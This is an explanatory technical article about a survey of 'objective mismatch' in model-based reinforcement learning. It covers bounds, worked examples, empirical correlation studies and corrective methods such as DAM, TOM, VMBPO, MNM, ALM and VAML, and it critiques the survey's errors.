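# The survey by Ran Wei and coauthors on objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning

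## Why an accurate model can still lead to poor decisions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Model-free methods make this adjustment directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action, and then use it to work out which actions lead to more reward. Trials inside the model require only computation, so a model-based agent can often manage with fewer trials in the real world, which matters when each one puts wear on a robot.

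Designers usually train the dynamics model to predict well and the agent to earn reward, but a model that predicts more accurately doesn't always help the agent earn more reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, surveys attempts to solve it.

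Wei and coauthors searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for combinations of "objective mismatch", "model-based" and "reinforcement learning", then checked reference lists and papers citing the 2020 paper. They found 85 results and kept 46. To qualify, a paper had to offer a remedy or a training objective that accounts for how the model and policy will work together, which they call a decision-aware objective. They excluded papers that only discussed the problem. The 46 papers are therefore a good record of what people have tried, but they are a poor guide to how often the mismatch causes harm, since a researcher who found it harmless would have had no remedy to publish. Wei and coauthors also excluded several neighbouring fields, including state abstraction, meta reinforcement learning, Bayesian reinforcement learning and active inference, a Bayesian approach with roots in neuroscience.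 They sorted the remaining papers into four families: distribution correction, control as inference, value equivalence and differentiable planning. They take the reward function as given and mention rewards that fail to express what their designers want only in a short closing statement.

### The learning loop and the usual guarantee

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $M$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent acts by a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards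 discounted:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return in the real environment, $J_M(\pi)$. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

The agent does not know $M$, so a model-based agent repeats three steps. It acts in the environment and stores each transition. It updates its learned model $\hat M$ on the stored transitions. Then it improves its policy with the help of $\hat M$. For the second step most algorithms use maximum likelihood training, which fits the model so that the observed transitions are as probable as possible under it:

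$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the store of past transitions. The formula does not include reward, so a misjudged probability counts the same whether the states involved have high value or none.

The usual defence of this practice is that a sufficiently accurate model must also give accurate returns. Wei and colleagues state the guarantee as their Theorem 2.1, which they take from earlier work. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. Let $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ be an upper limit on the average divergence between true and modelled transitions, over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be a limit on the divergence, in any state, between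 the new policy and the one that collected the data. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

The left side is the error in the estimated return. The first term on the right comes from the model and the second from the change of policy.

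The bound is correct but very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the fraction is about 14,000 and the square root is 0.1, so the first term alone is about 1,400. Yet no return in this environment can exceed 100, the return from earning the maximum reward at every step forever. The model error would have to shrink to about five billionths to bring the first term down to 1. At realistic error levels, the theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

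Wei and colleagues raise two further difficulties. In a complex environment, the model error may never reach zero, even with unlimited data, because the model lacks the capacity or has the wrong form. The second term stays small only while the new policy stays close to the old one, but the purpose of learning is usually to move away from the old policy.

### One decision, two models

A small example, not taken from the survey, illustrates the gap. An agent can stay, which is worth 0, or go. Going leads to one of two good places, G1 or G2, each worth 3, or to a crash, C, worth −20. The true probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so the expected value of going is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, and the agent should go.

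| | G1 | G2 | C | KL divergence from the truth | Value of going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.7 | go |
| Model A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.015 | −0.68 | stay |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.7 | go |

Model A is by far the better predictor. Given a hundred transitions in the true proportions, the data are about $10^{30}$ times as probable under A as under B, so maximum likelihood training would select A. Yet an agent that plans with A makes the wrong choice. The right choice depends on the probability of a crash, and going is better only if that probability is below 3/23, or about 0.13. A's estimate is only slightly wrong, but it falls on the wrong side of this threshold. B is badly wrong about which good place the agent will reach, which makes no difference to the decision.

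With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, maximum likelihood training would find them. The problem in the example arises only when the model has to be wrong about something, because maximum likelihood training then favors some errors over others without taking reward into account.

### How errors grow, and how policies find them

Two mechanisms make the problem worse over longer horizons. The first is compounding error. To look twenty steps ahead, an agent feeds the model's predictions back into the model nineteen times, each time starting from a state that is already slightly wrong. If every step adds an error of the same size and the dynamics enlarge the existing error by 10 per cent, the total after twenty steps is about 57 times the one-step error. Training on single transitions never directly penalizes this accumulation.

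The second mechanism is model exploitation, in which a policy uses errors in the model to reach returns that exist only in the model. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that heads for the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. This can happen without intent because policy optimization searches for whatever scores highest in the model, and a plan can score highest either because it is good or because errors in the model inflate its score. A more thorough search finds more plans with inflated scores.

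*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how much a model's errors can worsen the planner's choice. Let $g$ be the largest gap between a plan's cost in the model and its true cost, among all the plans the planner considers. The chosen plan's cost in the model is no higher than that of the plan with the lowest true cost. The model misjudges each plan's cost by at most $g$, so the chosen plan's true cost is at most $2g$ higher than the best plan's.

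In the example above, with cost as negative value, $g$ is 1.38 for Model A and 0 for Model B, so it ranks the models correctly, unlike KL divergence. But computing $g$ requires the true costs. Average error on the training data is no substitute, because candidate plans generally lead to states outside those data, where even a model with no training error can be wrong by any amount. Wei and colleagues put most of the blame on costs that the model underestimates, but overestimating costs can hurt too, as when Model A makes the best plan look worse than doing nothing.

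### The measurements that named the problem

Lambert and colleagues traced the mismatch to a practice borrowed from control engineering. In system identification, engineers first collect data that cover all of a system's states and actions, then fit one model good enough for any task, and only then design a controller. A model-based learner, by contrast, has little data, most of it collected while pursuing one goal.

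To see whether likelihood still predicts reward under those conditions, they collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. All came from PETS, an algorithm that learns probabilistic neural-network models and plans by sampling many action sequences. For each model, they compared the log-likelihood of a test dataset with the controller's average reward over ten trials. The correlation depended heavily on where the test data came from.

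| Task | Expert trajectories | The agent's own trajectories | Points from the whole state space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.59 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

A perfect correlation, which Lambert and colleagues write should occur if the method's assumptions fully held, is too strict a standard because reward varies from trial to trial and has a ceiling. In one of their cartpole runs, reward reached its maximum of 180 well before the model stopped improving, and a flat stretch at the top lowers the correlation without doing any harm. The figures in the last column are also low partly because the test points overlap little with the states used to train the PETS models. Even so, correlations of 0.07 and 0.34 are weak for a measure that practitioners use to choose between models. Calculating the likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single transitions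 raised the correlation slightly.

Their other experiment is harder to explain away. They took a cartpole model with which the controller earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The changes they found cut the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. This proves that a bad model can have nearly the same parameters as a good one and a likelihood at least as high. The experiment does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, since here an optimizer was searching for one.

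They also tried to keep the model's errors away from the states that matter for the task by weighting each training example by $c\,e^{-d^*}$, where $d^*$ is its distance from the best trajectory, so that nearby transitions counted most. On cartpole, the agent then learned from fewer data points, though its results became more variable with larger datasets. Training too narrowly also backfired, because a controller that strayed slightly from the best trajectory reached states the model had not been trained on. The larger obstacle is that computing the weights requires the best trajectory in advance, and an agent that had it would hardly need the model. Weighting by reward avoids this problem, but it would concentrate accuracy around the goal and neglect the states leading to it.

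### Two reasons for caution

A weak link between model accuracy and return may have a cause other than the training objective. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) studied value expansion methods, which simulate a few steps with the model to improve estimates of the value function. They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which removed all model error. On five control tasks, with up to thirty simulated steps and nine random seeds, the perfect model did barely better than the learned one. Performance mostly peaked at around five steps. Retrace, a model-free method that reuses stored real trajectories, came close to both with almost no extra computation. A follow-up by Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, also concluded that the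 bottleneck is something other than model accuracy.

Better control over which errors the model makes can improve these methods only a little, at least if it works by making value estimates more accurate. The finding does not apply to every use of a model. Palenicek and colleagues left out methods in the style of Dyna, an early algorithm that trains the policy on simulated transitions as if they were real, because a perfect model obviously helps those methods.

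The other reason for caution is theoretical. In a Markov decision process, the probability of a whole history is a product of one-step probabilities, so an agent that keeps a full probability distribution over possible dynamics and updates it on single transitions loses no information from the data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that learning from one-step transitions is then optimal in principle, for both the model and the policy. But the policy has to plan with the entire distribution, weighting every candidate model by its probability, which is intractable in general. Practical agents keep one best-fitting model or a handful of them. On this view, the mismatch comes from discarding uncertainty about the dynamics, not from training the model to predict. The survey mostly leaves this argument aside, since Bayesian reinforcement learning is among the fields it excludes.

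### What current world models show

Several groups have since made the same comparison with learned dynamics models, now called world models, many of which work from images. Their results appear to conflict because the comparisons differed in how much the models varied and in the states on which the researchers measured error.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts a compressed representation of the next image instead of its pixels. They trained a published model further on a simulated block-pushing task and measured prediction error and planning success after every epoch (one pass through the data). The first epoch cut the prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90 to 94.4 per cent. Four more epochs cut the error by another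 11 per cent but did not change planning success. Across the fifteen later checkpoints, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

Success may have stopped rising because it was already near its maximum, so the researchers looked separately at starting positions that were rare in the training data, where success began at only 80 per cent. There too, it rose in the first epoch and then stopped rising. However, fifty trials cannot reveal differences in success smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, and the model's error varied by only 15 per cent over those checkpoints, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. On a second task, navigating through a doorway between two rooms, cutting the error by 93 per cent brought no detectable gain in planning.

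You and colleagues ran the comparison that their bound suggests. Across their runs on two tasks, prediction error on held-out data had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while a score for accuracy on the states that the planner reaches had a rank correlation of 0.62. In one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest error succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and the one before it succeeded 98 per cent of the time. They had only three seeds per condition, and choosing models by the new score did not beat choosing them by measured success. The results are therefore better evidence that held-out error predicts success poorly than that the new score is useful for choosing models.

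The type of error matters as well as its location. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and half of the twelve state variables are irrelevant to the task. Across 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the relevant variables alone. Two models whose total error agreed to within 1 per cent succeeded 97 and 37 per cent of the time. This resembles the example of Models A and B on a larger scale. The result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the planner reads only the relevant variables. The researchers also knew which variables were relevant, and their method did not work well when they had to estimate relevance from a learned model.

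Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *World-in-World* that good-looking predictions from video models did not guarantee success in navigation and manipulation tasks. Success depended more on how faithfully the video followed the agent's actions. Further training on recorded actions and their outcomes helped more than switching to a stronger video generator.

Other studies find that better prediction goes with better performance. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, compared six ways for a simulated wheeled robot to estimate its position while following a path, under 24 sensing conditions. When the estimators received sensor corrections during the test, as they would in use, their error had a rank correlation of 0.923 with the robot's deviation from the path. For twenty-step predictions without corrections, the correlation was still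 0.774, but choosing the estimator with the lowest error gave the wrong one in 18 of the 24 conditions, compared with 5 when corrections were included. The six estimators ranged from dead reckoning alone to a well-tuned filter with a learned correction, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easy to get.

The same holds for *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), which compares 41 neural networks given very different amounts of training in predicting the state of a Rubik's cube. The more accurately a simple probe could read the state of a full-size cube from a network's internal activity, the more cubes the network solved after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.98. The same network represents the cube and chooses the moves, so there is no separate planner to exploit the model's errors.

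*ProWorld* (2026), a video world model for testing robot policies without a robot, provides the most direct check on the quantity in Theorem 2.1. Over twelve pairs of policy and task, success rates in the model had a correlation of 0.95 with real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. Estimates of return can evidently be far more accurate than the theorem's worst case. However, the fitted line implies that a policy that always fails in reality would succeed about 10 per cent of the time in the simulation, down from 18 per cent before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data. A policy optimizer searches for such overestimates, so a simulator that ranks finished policies well may still be a risky place to train new ones.

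## Reweighting the data, and treating control as inference

An agent can learn from a flawed model if it can estimate how much more or less likely each transition is under the model than in the real environment. Distribution correction uses these estimates to reweight data. Control as inference includes them in a single objective that trains the model and the policy together.

Wei and colleagues divide distribution correction methods by the source of the unsuitable samples. In model-shift, the agent evaluates its policy on transitions from the learned model instead of the environment. In policy-shift, it fits the model to transitions that earlier policies collected, many in states the current policy no longer visits. The survey covers one method for model-shift and four for policy-shift.

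### Correcting samples from the wrong model

The model-shift method is DAM, which Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built on importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, in the real environment, and $q(\tau)$ its probability in the model under the same policy. If $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return, then

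$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]$$

The policy and the starting distribution appear in both $p$ and $q$, so they cancel in the ratio $p/q$, leaving a product of one-step weights, $w(s,a,s')=M(s'\mid s,a)/\hat M(s'\mid s,a)$. Each reward only has to be multiplied by the weights of the transitions that led up to it.

In the earlier example of staying or going, Model A's probability of a crash was 0.16 instead of 0.10. The weight of a crash is therefore 0.625, and that of each good place is about 1.07. With these weights, the value of going is 0.7, its true value, and the agent makes the right choice.

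The agent does not know $M$, so DAM estimates the weights from samples alone, using a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones. For a state and action from the stored data, DAM trains the classifier on both the real next state and one drawn from the model. The best possible classifier assigns the probability $D=M/(M+\hat M)$ to "real", so $D/(1-D)$ is the weight. The same estimator is still used elsewhere. *DexDICE* (2026) trains two of them for learning from demonstrations, and *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to image-style generative models.

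Haghgoo and colleagues argue that telling real transitions from simulated ones is often easier than predicting transitions, especially when states have many dimensions. But if the task is so easy that the classifier can always spot a simulated transition, every weight is close to zero and the weighted average is worthless. The identity also requires the model to give some probability to every transition that can really happen.

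Long trajectories cause another problem, because the weights multiply. If an agent faced Model A's transition a hundred times in a row, the product of the weights would still average 1, but its standard deviation would be about 3.6. With Model B, the standard deviation would reach about 1,600 after ten transitions. Although Model B led to the right decision without any correction, its samples are very poorly suited to importance sampling.

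DAM's answer is to train the model for low variance. If returns are never negative, the variance is smallest when

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{R(\tau)\,p(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_p[R(\tau)]}$$

Under this distribution, every trajectory's weighted return equals the true expected return, so one sample would be enough. Computing $q^*$ exactly would require the very quantity the agent wants to estimate, but moving the model towards it requires only a change to maximum likelihood training, which weights each trajectory by its return:

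$$\max_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \log \hat M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The resulting model is deliberately biased towards fortunate outcomes and relies on the discriminator to undo the bias.

Haghgoo and colleagues tested DAM on two small driving tasks of their own. In IcyRoad, a car that goes too fast may swerve off either side of the road. In Intersection, an oncoming car turns left or right with equal probability. The baseline fitted its model by maximum likelihood and planned by sampling random action sequences and picking the best. The survey wrongly describes this baseline as a Dyna-style algorithm. Haghgoo and colleagues tried each method with a Gaussian model, which can represent only one cluster of outcomes, and with a mixture model that can represent several. The table gives average returns after ten rounds of training.

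| Method | IcyRoad, Gaussian | IcyRoad, mixture | Intersection, Gaussian | Intersection, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.71 | 5.34 | 62.67 | 29.58 |
| Return-weighted model only | 0.86 | 4.55 | 31.40 | 31.30 |
| Discriminator only | 4.88 | 3.30 | 87.79 | 60.18 |
| Both (DAM) | 2.32 | 7.94 | 46.76 | 97.72 |

The full method with a mixture model did best on both tasks. But with a Gaussian model, adding return weighting to the discriminator worsened the results, and return weighting alone gave half the baseline's return on Intersection. Each figure averages only three runs, with standard errors as high as 3.5 on IcyRoad and 22 on Intersection. Both tasks also give negative rewards for accidents, which fits poorly with the assumption behind $q^*$.

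The paper is also inconsistent, because its pseudocode multiplies rewards by $D$ instead of $D/(1-D)$. A perfect model would then get a weight of one half at every step, shrinking a reward ten steps ahead about a thousandfold. If the experiments ran the pseudocode as printed, part of the effect may come from this extra discounting.

### Fitting the model to the current policy

Policy shift matters most when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. In *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car on a road through rocky terrain. Early in training, the policy is nearly random and mostly drives over rocks. Maximum likelihood training keeps fitting the model to those data long after the policy has learned to stay on the road.

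Their method, TOM, works with the transition occupancy $d_M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the discounted frequency of each transition when policy $\pi$ acts under dynamics $M$. For positive rewards, they derive the bound

$$\log J_M(\pi)\;\ge\;-D_f\!\left(d_{\hat M}^{\pi}\,\|\,d_{M}^{\pi}\right)+\mathbb{E}_{d_{\hat M}^{\pi}}\left[\log R(s,a)\right]+\text{constant}$$

where $D_f$ is a divergence at least as large as KL. The derivation rewrites the real expected reward as a weighted average over the model's transitions, as DAM does. It then applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

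The divergence term is the model's objective, which is for the policy to encounter the same transitions in the model as in reality. The other term is the policy's objective. Ma and colleagues treat it as ordinary reinforcement learning inside the model, but it contains $\log R$ instead of $R$, which can favour a policy with steadier rewards over one with a higher expected reward.

Measuring the model's occupancy directly would require long simulations, with their compounding errors. TOM avoids them by borrowing from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to visit the same states and actions as an expert while the environment stays fixed. Here the policy stays fixed and the model does the matching. The procedure has three steps:

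1. A discriminator compares the agent's latest 1,000 transitions with the whole store and estimates $\ell(s,a,s')$, the logarithm of how much more frequent each transition is under the current policy.
2. An auxiliary function $u(s,a)$ learns, much like a value function with $\ell$ in place of reward, how relevant each state and action is to the current policy.
3. Each stored transition gets the weight $f_\star'\!\left(\ell(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(s',a')]-u(s,a)\right)$, where $f_\star'$ is an increasing function that depends on the chosen divergence. The model then trains by weighted maximum likelihood.

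Unlike the weights that Lambert and colleagues tried on cartpole, TOM's do not require knowing the best trajectory in advance. The true dynamics satisfy TOM's matching objective perfectly, so its weights mainly affect where a model with limited capacity is accurate, whereas DAM's weighting by return changes what even a model with unlimited capacity would learn.

Ma and colleagues first tested TOM on the road and rocks with a linear model, which can describe the road but not the rocks. The data were mostly random driving plus a few expert trajectories, one of which served as the current policy. TOM did far better than maximum likelihood training, and it gave the highest weights to data from the road. This test was close to the best case for TOM because the experimenters supplied an example of good driving.

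The broader test used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with up to 300,000 environment steps and four seeds. The main baseline was model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a widely used algorithm that fits its model by maximum likelihood and trains its policy on short simulated rollouts. TOM did best overall on four of the five robots, and its return on Humanoid, one of the hardest, was at least 60 per cent higher than MBPO's. The learning curves show the best average return reached up to each point in training, so they would not show any later decline.

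Ma and colleagues also checked TOM's weights on a dataset they built, whose first half was random and whose second half came from a steadily improving policy. With the fully trained policy as the target, the weights stayed low in the first half and rose through the second, sometimes unevenly, so recency is a useful but imperfect guide to relevance.

The other policy-shift methods use different weights:

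- PDML, from *Live in the Moment* (2022), weights the data from each past policy by how close that policy is to the current one.
- AMPL, from *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (2022), weights each state and action by how much more often the current policy visits it than the policy that collected the data.
- GAMPS, from *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search* (2019), gives more weight to transitions that have more influence on the policy's gradient, the direction in which learning changes the policy.

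An early version of PDML was among TOM's baselines. It learned faster at first on Hopper and Walker but ended with lower returns.

### Inferring how success would come about

Control as inference starts by assuming that the agent did well and then infers which trajectories would explain it. The usual device is an optimality variable $\mathcal O_t$, which equals 1 if the agent acted optimally at step $t$, with

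$$P(\mathcal O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp(\eta R(s_t,a_t))$$

Here $\eta>0$ sets how strongly reward counts. Strictly, this is a probability only if no reward is positive, but the derivation does not depend on that. Let $p(\tau)$ combine the real dynamics with some baseline policy $\pi_0$. The log-probability that every step was optimal then has a lower bound for any other trajectory distribution $q$, again by Jensen's inequality:

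$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{\eta\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)}\right]\;\ge\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\right]-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Most earlier methods gave $q$ the real dynamics, which left only a policy to learn. Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, put the learned model into $q$ as well. The KL divergence then splits into a policy term and a model term, and their method, VMBPO, maximizes

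$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t \eta R(s_t,a_t)-\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}-\log\frac{\hat M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right]$$

over both $\hat M$ and $\pi$. It then moves the baseline policy to the improved one and repeats. The best model under this objective is proportional to $M(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$, where $V$ is the value function for the objective. The model therefore exaggerates the probability of good outcomes. In the example of staying or going, with $\eta=1$, it would put the probability of a crash at about one in 88 billion instead of one in ten.

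Eysenbach and colleagues objected that VMBPO optimizes the wrong quantity. The left side of the bound is at least $\eta$ times the expected return, so VMBPO raises a lower bound on an upper bound, which guarantees nothing about return. For small $\eta$, the left side divided by $\eta$ is roughly the expected return plus $\eta/2$ times its variance, so the objective rewards risk-taking.

In the example, with $\eta=1$, the VMBPO objective favours going until the probability of a crash reaches 0.95, far above the correct threshold of 0.13. With $\eta=0.1$, its threshold is still 0.29. Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed the problem in a three-state environment where wind blows the agent out of the most rewarding state half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and earned less than it would have elsewhere.

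Chow and colleagues' benchmarks use standard robot simulators, which are deterministic, so luck plays little part in them. On Hopper, VMBPO averaged 2,695 and MBPO 2,203, with standard deviations of over 900. On Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the two were within 1 per cent of each other.

### A lower bound on return, and an optimistic model

Eysenbach and colleagues' alternative, Mismatched No More (MNM), has one optimality variable for the whole trajectory, with a probability proportional to the return. The probability of success is then proportional to the expected return itself, and maximizing one maximizes the other. For positive rewards, further use of Jensen's inequality gives a bound that holds for every model and policy:

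$$\log J_M(\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left((1-\gamma)\log\frac{R(s_t,a_t)}{1-\gamma}+\log\frac{M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right)\right]$$

The survey's version leaves out the factors of $1-\gamma$, so it is no longer a lower bound. Suppose the model is perfect, every reward is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The return is 1,000, whose logarithm is about 6.9. The original formula gives exactly this logarithm, while the survey's gives 230. Eysenbach and colleagues also drop the factor on the reward in their practical formula, which with this $\gamma$ gives reward 100 times as much weight relative to realism.

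MNM's ideal model is optimistic too. For a tighter version of the bound, the best trajectory distribution is $p(\tau)R(\tau)$, rescaled to sum to 1. DAM uses the same distribution to reduce variance. The distribution is optimistic because it assumes success, and trajectories that end well are more likely to have included good luck.

The penalty for unrealistic transitions stops this optimism from misleading the policy. Adding 21 to each reward in the example makes them all positive, so that staying is worth 21, reaching a good place 24 and crashing 1. The optimistic model puts the probability of a crash at 0.5 per cent, which makes the average reward for going 23.9. The penalty lowers the value of going to 21.7, which is correct and still better than staying. If the true probability of a crash were one half, going would be worth 12.5 and the agent would stay.

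Eysenbach and colleagues observed the optimism in a ten-by-ten grid where random noise pushed the agent in all directions equally. In MNM's model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal, so the goal appeared easier to reach than it was. MNM solved the task faster than an agent that learned from a perfect model, perhaps because the optimistic model led it to the sparse reward sooner. In another grid, they forced the model to make the same predictions for whole blocks of nine cells, which blurred the obstacles. With the penalty, the agent kept clear of the blurred areas and reached the goal, whereas without it the agent tried to walk through a wall.

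On robots, however, the penalty hurt performance. It discourages the policy from visiting places where the model is wrong, and new data from those places would often help most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the policy's reward and kept only the new model objective, in a variant called MnM-approx. The survey credits the robot results to the full method, but they came from this variant, which has no lower bound. Its policy collects ordinary reward in an optimistic model, a combination that overestimates return according to Eysenbach and colleagues' own analysis.

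MnM-approx still roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four tasks of a robot-hand benchmark, where contact makes the dynamics hard to predict. It also beat SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, on two of those four. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were more accurate and more stable than MBPO's, which grew very large. These results support the model objective, but they do not test the guarantee. In the pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would drift towards the gripper before the gripper touched it.

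### Predicting the agent's own encodings

Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-based RL*, extended MNM to agents that compress each observation before making predictions. Their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), has an encoder $e(z\mid s)$ that turns a state into a short code $z$, a model $m(z'\mid z,a)$ that predicts the next code, and a policy that acts on codes. The objective is the same kind of lower bound, with the realism term replaced by

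$$\log e(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})-\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$$

This substitution works because Ghugare and colleagues kept the real state dynamics in both $p$ and $q$, where they cancel. The two distributions then differ only in the codes, which come from the encoder in $p$ and from the model in $q$. During training, the model predicts several codes ahead along a recorded sequence of actions, and it is trained to match the codes that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the states that followed. The agent learns to predict its own encodings without reconstructing observations. When the policy trains on imagined actions, no real next state exists, so a classifier estimates the realism term.

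After 200,000 environment steps, ALM did best on four of five MuJoCo tasks. It scored 5,306 on a simplified humanoid, where the best baseline scored 1,470, and 3,006 on Walker2D, where the best baseline scored 878. Ghugare and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, so implementation differences may explain some of the gap. In their own comparison, ALM learned from about as few trials as MBPO and the model-free algorithm REDQ, in roughly a sixth of the computing time. The survey presents ALM as a method for visual tasks, but these experiments used numerical states, not images.

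In theory, ALM's ideal model favours high-return trajectories, as MNM's does, but this optimism does not explain ALM's results. Removing the value term from the training of the encoder and model made little difference. Removing the term that matches predictions to encodings did serious damage. On HalfCheetah, the predictions then diverged after two steps instead of staying accurate for about twenty. Wei and colleagues infer that a decision-aware objective may not need to bias the model at all. ALM's practical version also scales the classifier term by 0.1 and omits the logarithm of the reward, so it no longer guarantees a lower bound.

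### The price of the corrections

Most of these methods replace one uncertain estimate with several. VMBPO needs eight neural networks, and TOM adds a discriminator and an auxiliary function to an ordinary model-based agent. Their guarantees hold only if the estimated ratios are right. A discriminator learns from transitions already collected, and each policy update can lead to states and actions absent from that data. A policy can exploit the discriminator's errors there, just as it can exploit the model's.

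MNM's bound has a further weakness in deterministic environments. If only one next state is possible, a model that spreads its predictions even slightly puts probability on impossible transitions, which makes the penalty infinite. The bound still holds but is useless, and if the penalty is finite in practice, that is because the classifier is imperfect.

Control as inference also requires the designer to choose how $p$ and $q$ break down into policies, models and encoders. The objective then follows almost mechanically. ALM's convenient cancellation came from a breakdown chosen by hand. Wei and colleagues consider this manual choice a possible bottleneck. They note that researchers have automated similar choices for purely predictive models, but found no extension to reinforcement learning.

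## Models that need only get values right, and planners trained end to end

Distribution correction and control as inference usually need an extra estimator to compare the model's transitions with real ones. Value equivalence and differentiable planning avoid that comparison. Value-equivalence methods train the model to produce accurate values, even if its other predictions are wrong. Differentiable planning trains the model on how well the resulting plans or value estimates perform in the real environment.

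### The value-aware loss

To estimate what an action is worth, an agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, a step called a Bellman update. All the model contributes to this step is the average value of the next state. In 2017 Farahmand and colleagues built a training objective on this observation, value-aware model learning (VAML):

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{V\in\mathcal V}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s'')]\Big|^2\right]$$

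Here $\mathcal V$ is a set of candidate value functions. In the earlier choice between staying and going, the squared value error is about 1.90 for Model A and 0 for Model B, so the model that leads to the right decision scores better on this measure.

The agent does not know the true value function while it is learning the model, so VAML minimizes the model's error on whichever candidate in $\mathcal V$ makes that error largest. Wei and colleagues report that VAML gave better value estimates and higher returns than maximum likelihood training in a small environment with a deliberately coarse model. But training has to search repeatedly for the worst candidate, which is feasible when values are linear in a few features and very hard when $\mathcal V$ contains every function a neural network can represent.

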